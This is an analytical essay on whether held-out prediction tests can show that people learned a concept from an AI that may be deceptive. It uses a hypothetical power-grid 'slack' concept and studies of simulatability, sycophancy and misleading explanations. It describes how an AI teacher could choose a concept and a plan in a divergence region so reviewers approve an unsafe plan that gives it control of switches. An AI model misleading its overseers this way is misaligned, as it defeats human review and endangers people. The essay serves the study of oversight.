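# Held-out prediction tests for concepts taught by an AI that may be deceptive

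## The prediction test and why an honest teacher cannot be assumed

A held-out prediction test checks whether a person has learned a concept. The person studies some examples, then uses the concept to predict the answers to cases not used in the teaching, and an examiner compares the predictions with the known answers. In AI research the idea goes back to the computer scientist Donald Michie, who thought that a really good machine learner should be able to teach. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three grades of machine learner. A weak learner gets better at predicting as it sees more data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong one conveys it to people in a form that measurably improves their own performance. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated ultra-strong learning in 2018. Their participants could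 not reliably work out a relational concept from examples alone, but they could apply a definition learned by a program to new cases.

Michie's scheme assumes that the machine doing the teaching has nothing to gain. People have to rely more on the test when an AI proposes a plan they cannot judge with the concepts they have, offers to teach them a concept for judging it, and has or may have a stake in their verdict.

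### A power grid and a concept called slack

Suppose an AI proposes a new configuration for a regional power grid, specifying which lines to connect, which switches to leave open, and how much power to send along each route. When a line fails, its power shifts immediately to the remaining lines, and if one of those overloads and fails too, the failure can spread. The engineers need to know whether the new configuration would survive the loss of a line, but they cannot find out without risking a failure on the live grid. The plan relies on thousands of automatic controllers that react to one another, and the engineers' simulators do not cover networks of that kind.

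So the AI teaches them a concept it calls "slack", which is roughly the room a configuration leaves for power to flow by another route when a line fails. A configuration is supposed to survive a line failure if it has enough slack, and to fail otherwise.

The AI first teaches the engineers by going through past configurations with them, pointing out where each had slack and where it had none, and telling them how each one fared. The engineers then get a batch of configurations that the lessons left out, called the held-out cases, and predict whether each one survived. The held-out cases and a scoring rule make up the prediction test. An examiner marks the predictions against an answer key, which might be outage records, experiments or the AI's own claims. If the score is high enough, the engineers examine the plan, find plenty of slack in it, and approve it.

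Here the AI is the teacher and the engineers are the reviewers. The taught concept is whatever rule the engineers end up using, which may differ from the rule the AI itself uses. The AI's proposed configuration is the plan under review, and it is the only case the answer key doesn't cover.

The test is attractive because the engineers can see for themselves that slack works on cases they can check, without taking the AI's word for it. Using slack to judge the plan still requires trust. A good record on the held-out cases supports a verdict on the plan only if the plan resembles those cases in the ways that matter, and the engineers needed a new concept precisely because they did not know what matters. The AI may know, and it also knows the plan and chose the concept.

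### AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters

The clearest real case of such teaching comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people had not, and to teach them to four top grandmasters.

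The researchers looked in AlphaZero's neural network for concepts, which they defined as directions in the network's internal activity that separated the line of play AlphaZero preferred from inferior lines its search had considered. This gave them far more candidates than they could use, so they filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of the network on examples of it and checked whether that version then did better on unseen examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

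The lessons had three phases. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, as a baseline. The researchers then showed the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, the grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words. The researchers report a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which seems to include the repeats in the second phase, so the held-out test had only 12 to 16 puzzles.

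| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain as printed (points) | Gain from the fractions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 | 9 |

All four players improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points on the printed figures. In the last row, the count and the percentage don't match. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, gave that player's scores as 38% and 44%. The second score fits 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15, so the published table probably pairs an old percentage with a corrected count. Together, the four players went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

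The results are more mixed by concept. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes in that pattern across 13 concepts cannot give a standard error below about 0.3. With a corrected standard error, the average gain is probably still distinguishable from zero, but by a smaller margin. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

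The scoring standard matters more here than the arithmetic. A grandmaster solved a puzzle by finding AlphaZero's move. The preprint adds that the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a miss. The right move was still AlphaZero's, even though at least one puzzle had several viable moves, so the teacher determined which answers were correct. That is tolerable in chess because AlphaZero's record of wins shows its strength.

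The protocol also describes no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's play in between. Schut and colleagues did run a similar comparison for their AI students, training some on random positions. They concede that the lessons may have partly primed the human players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to such priming.

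Including a comparison group that learns without explanations can change the conclusion about whether explanations help. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people how to pick the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. One group learned from examples alone, a second also got explanations written by large language models, and a third got short explanations by experts. The machine-written explanations gave no advantage over learning from examples alone, although other language models, acting as judges, had rated them above hand-made templates. The experts' explanations helped only the learners who had started out stronger.

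AlphaZero had no motive to mislead anyone. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* notes that the program never saw a human game and that nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. A grandmaster's beliefs could not affect anything it was optimising. It also had no opportunity to mislead, because the researchers extracted and filtered the concepts and randomly split the puzzles between teaching and test. The study is good evidence that a machine can teach experts something new and that a prediction test can detect the learning, but it did not examine how the test performs when the teacher has something to gain by misleading the students.

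### Prediction as a measure of understanding

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) proposed a general version of this kind of test in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. Agentic interpretability is their term for a conversation in which a language model works out what its user knows and misunderstands, and uses that to help the user understand the model. Since nobody can inspect the user's understanding directly, they suggest measuring it by prediction. They define a machine concept as any property whose value the machine itself determines, such as whether it would judge a given answer to be good. The model might explain that it favours flowery language. The user then sees new answers and predicts the model's judgement on each, and the examiner compares these predictions with the judgements the model gives.

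For a concept of that kind, the machine is the right answer key because the concept is about the machine. But slack is about the grid, so if the engineers let the AI mark their test, a perfect score would show only that they had learned to predict the AI, not that they could predict whether the lines would overload. When the machine cannot supply the answers, Kim and colleagues fall back on how well people do at the final task, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. For the engineers, that would mean running the plan and watching what happens, which the procedure was meant to help them avoid.

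Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the approach is "less suitable for high-stakes safety situations with potentially deceptive models". They argue that a conversation can miss important behaviour in a model that tries to mislead its user, and that methods that examine the network's internals may be a better fit. They offer a partial answer called open-model surgery, in which researchers question the model while altering its internal workings, so that a deceptive model has to reconcile its explanations with what the interventions reveal. They suggest this as a research direction and report no trial of it. They also wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up. This is reasonable advice for a research field, but it does little for an engineer dealing with a particular AI and a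 particular plan. The model of the user that makes the AI a better teacher would also let it predict which flaws the engineers are likely to miss.

### Deceptive teachers and merely misleading ones

Researchers disagree about what makes an AI system deceptive. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects alone. A system deceives when its signals give the receiver false beliefs and lead to actions that benefit the system. A definition by Ward and colleagues, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts to algorithms, adds that the system does not operate as though the false proposition were true. Under that definition, true statements and omissions can both deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes cases by their cause. A language model may repeat a misconception because training made the false sentence likely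 or because the sentence can be expected to mislead, and these are different faults even when the words are identical.

For the grid case, the causal definition of deception is the useful one. Under this definition, a teacher is deceptive if it chooses what to teach, or which cases to show, at least partly because the reviewers will then believe something false about the plan, and that belief favours the verdict the teacher is disposed to bring about. That means the teacher would have given a different lesson if this one had not been likely to mislead. The teacher doesn't have to be conscious or tell lies, so the AI can be deceptive even if every configuration it shows the engineers is real and every outcome it reports is correct.

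A teacher can do the same damage without meeting this definition. Suppose the AI's developers train many versions of it and keep those whose pupils pass their tests and whose plans win approval. Many concepts will do about equally well on the test cases, but only some will make the AI's plan look safe. Versions that teach those concepts are more likely to win approval, whether or not the plan is safe. After enough rounds, the surviving versions teach concepts that pass the test and make the plan look safe, without needing to represent the plan's flaw or anyone's beliefs about it.

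There is evidence for the parts of this account. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards outputs people rate highly. The training raised approval but did not necessarily improve correctness, and evaluators more often marked wrong answers as correct, with high confidence. A model trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which indicates that the reward was the cause. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with their mistake to one that corrects it, and that the automated preference models used in training do too. The models in both studies are old, and the rates may not carry over, but the same selection pressure exists wherever developers train on approval.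 Even in the circuit experiment, language-model judges gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit, which Ai and colleagues call a critical error. Human experts made the final selection and could keep those explanations out of the lessons because they already understood circuits. The engineers reviewing the plan lack comparable knowledge.

So showing that the AI has no hidden aims does not settle whether its teaching is honest. Whether it has them does matter when the engineers change the test. A deceptive teacher that learns of a new check can plan around it the same day, whereas a teacher shaped by selection will probably get around it only after further training has rewarded doing so.

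### What a pass is taken to show

When the engineers pass the test, they are likely to conclude that slack is real, that they now understand it, and that they can rule on the plan. Passing supports some of these conclusions more than others.

The concept is true if configurations with enough slack survive a line failure across the whole range for which the AI recommends the concept. Correct predictions on held-out cases are evidence for this, provided that the answer key comes from the grid itself. But they are evidence only about the kinds of configuration in the test, and a concept can be right about all of those and wrong about others (a later section gives a numerical example).

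The test is best suited to showing that the reviewers have learned the concept, but even here a good score can have other causes. An engineer might remember how some of the old configurations fared, or judge them by experience without using slack at all. The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a related doubt about the grandmasters. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to that same square. Several moves later, a queen sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved. The blogger argues that strong players often know such an idea but miss the move because they overlook something deep in the variations. If so, the puzzles partly measured calculation, and a change in score between two short sets of them is weaker evidence of who had grasped the concept.

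The claim that slack settles this decision can be false even when the other two claims are true. The plan may involve a kind of network to which slack does not apply, and people are prone to applying a lesson too widely. *Transferable XAI* (2026) describes how users who too readily apply an AI's explanation to a new setting misunderstand that setting. Slack may also apply but leave out something that should decide the matter. For example, a configuration could survive any line failure but give the AI control of the switches. The grandmasters did not face this problem, because every test puzzle came from the same pool as the lessons and no further decision depended on the result.

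A deceptive teacher gains by teaching well and leaving the fault in the concept itself or in the step from the concept to the decision. The better the engineers have learned slack, the more reliably they will carry any error in it into the plan.

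## How the test is scored and what a passing score can hide

Suppose the engineers predict 88% of the held-out configurations correctly. That figure alone is weak evidence for slack, because experienced engineers might have managed 80% without the lesson. Researchers who test AI explanations therefore collect predictions with and without the explanation, and credit the explanation only with the difference. They are measuring simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict what a system will do on new inputs. The predictor is now usually another language model, since people are slow and expensive to test.

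The alternative, judging an explanation by whether it looks right, is unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined models that explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. When prompts guided the models with a rationale, their edits were closer to the reasons people give but less faithful to what the models' decisions depended on.

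### Scoring by the gain

The scoring rule in Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, is a good one to learn from. A model receives a case, such as a description of a patient, gives an answer and explains it. A predictor then sees a similar case from the same dataset and guesses how the model will answer that one. It guesses once knowing only the first case and the model's answer to it, and once with the explanation added. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct guesses, the normalized simulatability gain is

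$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

The denominator is the largest gain in accuracy that any explanation could produce. A value of 1 means the explanations enabled perfect prediction, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative value means the predictors did worse with them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, which removed about 35% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 95% scores much higher than a rise from 50% to 55% because it removes half of the remaining errors instead of a tenth.

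Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics datasets. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%.

The source of the gain is less clear. In a further experiment, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 family. They take the drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But in every family, explanations from outside the family still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found that one model's reasoning helped to predict other models. Part of the benefit seems to come from correcting the predictors' tendency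 to expect changes that don't occur. Without explanations, they expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, and the explanations cut that rate by roughly a third to a half.

The engineers' score could rise for a similar reason. Lessons in slack might stop them from expecting every heavily loaded line to fail, which would improve their predictions even if the concept were inaccurate in many other ways. Teaching a second group of engineers a plausible but irrelevant concept equally carefully would show how much of the gain is due to slack itself.

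Predictors can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how another model would classify texts, using a test set on which that model was right half the time. A predictor that simply classified every text correctly would score 50%. Yet predictors that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the other model's mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores little. In one task, predictors had to say whether the model would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. One method explained "dentist" with academic words that counted against the label, and another with dental words that counted for it. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

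Replacing the class names with neutral labels stopped the predictors from doing this but created another shortcut. The best-scoring explanation was then one that only revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a giveaway as a comparison and testing more heavily on cases that the model gets wrong. A lesson in slack could also contain a giveaway, for instance if it revealed that most of the recorded failures came from one district.

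### The gain depends on who is predicting

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, which gave a much less encouraging result. The predictor has to judge whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. An automated investigator looks for odd behaviour in the model's replies, then edits the prompt and samples new replies to find out what the behaviour depends on. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of a small program function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

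The models' ordinary explanations of their own behaviour did not help any of five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using the investigator's findings as examples. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. They were confident and specific, but often wrong. Separately, researchers asked the smaller trained model to explain verdicts it had given on stories after the user stated an opinion. Its explanations cited the user's opinion as a reason in 84% of the cases where the opinion had swayed the verdict, and in 82% of the cases where it had not.

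The strong predictors already did well from the transcript alone, so a wrong explanation could turn more of their correct predictions into errors. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest a similar pattern, although none of their predictors lost accuracy on average. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, from 65.0% to 76.9%, removing 34% of its errors. They raised the accuracy of the best predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, from 79.4% to 84.2%, removing 23% of its errors.

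This matters for the engineers, who are in the same position as the weak predictors because they cannot yet judge such configurations. Their score could rise even if the lesson would have misled someone who understood the grid better, and no such person is available to take the test.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because their tasks differed. Mayne and colleagues had models explain yes-or-no decisions about tabular data, whereas the investigator looked for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. A plan that nobody can yet judge is probably more like the unusual cases, so Mayne and colleagues' positive result is the riskier one to rely on.

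### When the test becomes a training target

Once a score exists, developers can train for it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for written reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. In one version, they added a cue to the original question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and left it out of the altered question. They rewarded reasoning that attributed the answer to the cue when the cue had decided it, and did not do so otherwise. In the other version, a language model wrote a range of related questions.

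Training raised the score on planted cues by about 35 points. On one dataset, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to cues that had not appeared in training. On the related questions, though, the gain was about 2 points, and Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two versions. Training also had less effect on cues that argued against an answer, raising the score from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

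In 2 of the 8 main comparisons, predictions improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, without any help from its reasoning. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) deliberately makes a model's behaviour easier to predict. Its method rewards agreement between a model's account of itself and its behaviour, and training can produce agreement by changing either one. Changing the account raised an auditor model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Changing the behaviour to fit the account cut the model's failure rate on a benchmark of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. Both results are welcome, but a high agreement score does not show whether the account or the behaviour changed.

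Before an AI is trained to give explanations that improve predictors' scores, a good score most likely means that its explanation captures what drives the answers, because the explanation hasn't been selected for its effect on predictors. After that training, any explanation that produces correct predictions on the kind of case used in training will earn the reward. A truthful explanation will still earn it, and may be the easiest way to do so when the cases are varied enough. But Hase and Potts's results suggest that the improvement may not extend beyond the kind of case used in training.

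If the AI's developers have trained it to get pupils through prediction tests, the engineers should treat a pass as evidence only about configurations like those used in the training, and ask what those were. An AI teacher may be able to help pupils pass even without this training. Hase and Potts found that describing the test in the prompt effectively improved the score, although training beat the best prompt by 25 points.

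### A good average can contain a bad group of cases

The gain is an average, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. In their data, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters has an overall gain of 33.7% across seven datasets, among the better results. But that average hides a gain of −30.4% on the dataset of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where predictors would have done better without the model's explanations.

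The researchers also counted explanations as highly misleading when all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. Among the ten models listed, the rate runs from 5.8% to 15.1%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The count probably includes some cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway, since it does not check whether they guessed right without the explanation. It still adds information that is missing from the average. GPT-5.2 has a higher gain than Gemini 3 Flash (34.7% against 30.8%, with overlapping error margins) but also a higher rate of highly misleading explanations (7.7% against 5.8%, with margins that do not overlap).

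A small failure can be enough for a deceptive teacher. If the concept of slack it teaches is right about 190 of 200 configurations and wrong about the ten with one unusual feature, the engineers can score 95%. They can get the same score with an honest teacher whose concept is wrong about ten scattered configurations. But if the plan has the unusual feature, the deceptive teacher's concept is much more likely to be wrong about it. Reporting results separately for each group of cases would expose the problem, but the examiner has to know which feature to group by, and the teacher may be the only one who does.

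### Misses below the pass mark

The test should not require a perfect score, because people misread diagrams, and a storm or a faulty relay can bring down a configuration that should have survived. Mayne and colleagues measured a similar limit by running two models repeatedly on the same questions. The models did not always give the same answer, so even a predictor that knew each model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8% for one and 91.0% for the other. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for about a third of the first model's shortfall from 100% and about a seventh of the second's.

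The pass mark has to be below 100%, so an engineer can pass without anyone explaining her misses. Say the pass mark is 90% and she scores 94 out of 100. In one of her six misses, a configuration she judged to have plenty of slack collapsed. Either she misjudged the slack, or slack does not protect configurations of that sort, in which case the miss may be the test's only warning about the plan. Because she passed, nobody has to investigate. Anyone who does would naturally ask the AI that taught her, which can point to a detail she overlooked.

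Comparing engineers helps to tell these explanations apart. If five engineers each err independently on 5% of cases, all five will miss the same case about once in three million. A miss they all share therefore points to the concept, the answer key or bad luck on the grid, and should be investigated whatever the total score. Real errors are not independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. GPT-5.2's predictors were each wrong about 18% of the time on average. If their errors were unrelated, all five would be wrong on about 0.02% of cases, but the observed rate was 7.7%. Agreement among engineers who took the same lessons also adds little support for the concept, because an error in the lessons reaches all of them.

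Examiners can make it harder for the AI to explain away wrong predictions by having each engineer write down how much slack she found before anyone reveals the outcome. Someone else can then check whether she applied the concept correctly. If she did, a wrong prediction counts against the concept of slack. If the AI responds by adding an exception to the concept, the amended version needs to be tested on new configurations, because the ones already tested have become teaching cases.

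### Predicting the AI and predicting the world

All the scores above use an AI model's own answers as the answer key. That key suits questions about the model, and researchers can easily get as many answers as they like by running the model again. But the engineers have to predict the grid, and a person's ability to predict the model can differ greatly from their ability to predict the grid.

Mayne and colleagues found that, with explanations, predictors guessed GPT-5.2's answers correctly about 82% of the time over seven datasets. GPT-5.2 was right about 67% of the time on the six datasets that have true answers (the moral dilemmas have none), so the two averages cover slightly different cases. If someone predicts a model perfectly, their predictions are right about the world exactly as often as the model is. On the breast cancer data, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about recurrence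 in 40% of cases at its medium reasoning setting. A student who had learned to predict it perfectly would also be right 40% of the time, and would do better by giving the opposite answer to every question.

Pres and colleagues ran one experiment in which both keys were available. They trained a model to imitate the flips of named coins with hidden biases, then prompted it for each coin's bias. They scored its answers against its own simulated flips and, separately, against the true biases. On coins held out of the consistency training, the fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.64 against its own flips and 0.63 against the true biases. The two scores were close because the model had learned its behaviour from the real coins and had no incentive to behave differently. If the engineers knew that the AI's verdicts matched the grid's real behaviour that closely, they could accept its verdict on the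 plan without the lessons.

If the AI that taught the concept also grades the test, it can keep the score high by calling every configuration with enough slack safe, whatever happens on the grid. Outage records and experiments give the engineers a better answer key, provided the AI did not compile the records or decide which outages counted as failures.

When the plan gives the AI something to control, the decision also depends on predicting the AI. If it will operate the switches, for example, the engineers need to know what it will do after a line fails, as well as how the power will flow. The published gains are of limited help with that, because Mayne and colleagues measured them where models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. They leave open how the results relate to settings where a model is trying to hide its reasons.

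Even with a sound key, the test is only a proxy for the decision. Karvonen and colleagues say that doing well on their own test has no use in itself, because anyone who can run the model can find out directly what an edit does. They consider explanations most valuable where no such check exists, and they defend the test as a proxy that is only as good as its overlap with the cases people care about.

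## How a concept can fit every tested case and fail on the plan

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say the end of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules predict different colors for an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2031.

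Nobody expects that emerald to be blue, but the emeralds examined so far can't be the reason, because they fit both rules. The same happens with ordinary words. In *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, Achille and Soatto (2022) consider a set of photographs labelled "kitchen" that might also fit "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". To single out kitchens, the set would need more variety, such as outdoor kitchens, kitchens in different materials and kitchens in poor light. Someone who doesn't yet know what a kitchen is cannot tell whether the set is varied enough. Achille and Soatto make the general claim that nobody can verify that a set of examples is enough to identify a concept without already knowing the concept.

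Tests have the same limit. A machine that has seen the first digits of π may predict the next thousand correctly and get the one after that wrong, so no finite test proves that it has grasped the number. Achille and Soatto conclude that a concept needs continuous validation and counts as understood only until a prediction fails. This works for a concept people use every day, because they can notice and correct errors. But the engineers in the grid example will use the concept of slack for one decision that may be hard to undo, so finding an error afterwards would not help them.

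### The concepts that survive the test

Suppose the engineers list every concept they are willing to consider and cross out each one that gives a wrong answer on a tested configuration. Those that remain are the surviving concepts, which learning theorists call the version space. If $C$ is the set of concepts under consideration, $T$ is the set of tested configurations and $y(x)$ is the true outcome for configuration $x$, then the surviving concepts are

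$$V(T) = \{\, c \in C : c(x) = y(x) \text{ for every } x \in T \,\}$$

Let $p$ be the plan. The test results determine whether $p$ is safe only if the correct concept was among the original candidates and every concept in $V(T)$, the set of candidates that fit every tested case, classifies $p$ the same way. If some concepts in $V(T)$ classify $p$ as safe and others classify it as unsafe, the results can't show which are right. When an AI supplies the concept, the verdict then depends on which one it chooses to teach, and to get the plan approved it needs only one concept in $V(T)$ that classifies $p$ as safe.

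The formula is generous to the test, because a pass mark below 100% lets a concept survive some wrong answers.

The length of the list also matters, because if it included every possible rule, no amount of testing could settle whether an untested plan is safe. For each surviving rule that calls the plan safe, another would give the same answers everywhere else but call the plan unsafe, so the survivors would always split evenly. Testing can only settle the question if the engineers refuse to consider most rules, as people do with grue. The quality of their reasons for excluding those rules therefore matters as much as the number of cases they test.

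### Eight configurations out of 1,024

In a small version of the grid, ten yes-or-no features describe each configuration, such as whether a particular line is connected or a particular group of controllers is switched on. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible configurations. Suppose slack predicts the outcome correctly for all of them except those in which seven particular features all hold. In those configurations, the controllers react to one another and bring down the grid even though it has plenty of slack. The other three features can take any values, so slack is wrong about $2^3 = 8$ configurations, or 0.78% of the total. These eight configurations, which include the plan, are the divergence region.

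Slack gives the right answer for 99.2% of all configurations. If the engineers tested all 1,016 configurations outside the divergence region, they would find no errors and still approve a plan that will fail. A random test of ordinary length could easily miss all eight configurations inside the region. A later section has the odds.

The engineers would also have little reason to suspect that their test included too few configurations similar to the plan. Each of the seven features holds in half of all configurations, so a random test of 200 would include each feature about 100 times. Slack is right about all 56 configurations that have exactly six of the seven features. An engineer who had checked all 56 would have good reason to trust slack on configurations very like the plan, even though it fails on the plan itself.

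The divergence region shrinks quickly as the dangerous combination gets longer.

| Features that must all hold | Configurations slack gets wrong | Share of all 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 50% |
| 3 | 128 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 8 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10% |

In the last row, slack is wrong only about the plan. No held-out case could reveal the error, because the plan is the one configuration whose outcome nobody can check. A formal game about altered functions, discussed later with the checks at the plan itself, starts from a similar situation.

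A plan drawn at random would be unlikely to fall among eight configurations out of 1,024, but the AI proposed this plan, as well as the concept. It could start from a concept that is nearly always right, look for a configuration where the concept fails, and propose that one. An AI with no wish to mislead could also propose such a configuration. If it searches for the configuration that combines the most slack with the lowest cost, the search may favour configurations whose slack overstates how safe they are.

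### A proxy that works only in the tested cases

The concept in this example rarely fails, but a concept can also pass the test while being wrong about a large share of all configurations, as long as the test includes none of them. Suppose that past operators left plenty of slack where the controllers were slow and nowhere else, and that the slow controllers were what kept those grids running. Slack would then predict every outcome in the records, but only because it went together with slow controllers. The AI's plan has plenty of slack but fast controllers. Testing more cases from the same records would eventually reveal a rare exception, but it would not expose a proxy like this one, because the records contain no configuration that has plenty of slack without slow controllers, or slow controllers without plenty of slack.

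Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved a version of this for explanations of predictive models. In their setting, people can't inspect the model, so they decide whether to trust it by reading a simpler rule that imitates it. The proof assumes that a person will trust the model if the rule mentions the features they want the model to use, leaves out the features they think it must not use, and matches the model's answers closely enough.

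The construction needs only two features, a wanted one $x_1$ and a forbidden one $x_2$, which are equal in every case that occurs. The model answers yes when $x_2 \geq 0$. According to the explanation, it answers yes when $x_1 \geq 0$. The explanation's measured error is therefore zero, yet it would lead a reader to trust a model that she would reject if she could see how it worked. A second theorem shows that, even without perfect correlation, a misleading explanation that matches the model well still exists if the permitted features can approximate the forbidden ones closely enough and a readable rule can capture how they do so.

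A single case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ would show that the explanation is wrong, but no such case occurs in the data. Someone would have to construct one, and would need to know that $x_2$ was worth separating from $x_1$.

### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested misleading explanations on people, and they describe their study as the first empirical demonstration that such explanations can manipulate trust in a model. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail. The model had to predict who would flee or commit another crime.

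The researchers first asked 47 law students, all of whom claimed at least some familiarity with bail decisions, which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students' answers clearly singled out race and gender as facts it should not use. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. One of its rules classed a black man who paid no rent as risky. The model correctly classified 83% of the defendants held back for testing.

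Forty-one of the 47 students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, chosen at random, along with a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Match with the model on held-out defendants | Students who would trust the model |
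|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation using race, gender, jail history and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation using none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation using jail history and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust was 9.8 times as high among students who saw the last explanation as among those who saw the model. The groups were tiny, and the percentages appear to represent 8 of 9 students against 1 of 11. If one more student who saw the model had trusted it, the ratio would have been about 4.9. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because if the explanation made no difference, random assignment would produce a split that lopsided about once in 1,700 tries.

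The explanations' accuracy had little to do with how much trust they won. The one that matched the model best won almost no trust, because it mentioned race and gender. The one that won the most trust still matched the model on 98.2% of held-out defendants. A student who learned it could have genuinely earned a high score on a demanding test of predicting the model and still had the wrong view on whether to deploy it.

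The students did not take a prediction test, were not practising lawyers, and read a finished explanation with no chance to ask questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the same model, such as by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show how much questioning helps. Unlike a deceptive teacher, the tool they questioned had no stake in the answer, and the students already knew that race was worth asking about.

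In the bail experiment, researchers had to find out what the students wanted to hear and build an explanation around it. The later experiments on reinforcement learning from human feedback suggest that a model can learn to do both through training on approval alone.

### A true concept that draws attention from what matters

The hardest problem for a prediction test is a concept that is accurate but doesn't cover everything important in the plan. For example, engineers might use an accurate concept of slack to judge a plan that also gives the AI control of the switches. A larger or better test of slack wouldn't help, because the engineers' predictions would all be correct.

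*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses persuasion that works by changing how people interpret facts they already have. In one example, from the technology bubble of the 1990s, stock analysts had an incentive to write favourably about companies that did poorly on ordinary financial measures, so they turned to measures such as page views. A 1998 report on Yahoo used five measures and listed growth in page views ahead of revenue and operating margins. An investor could have learned exactly what page views were, forecast them accurately for every company in a held-out set, and still paid too much for the shares.

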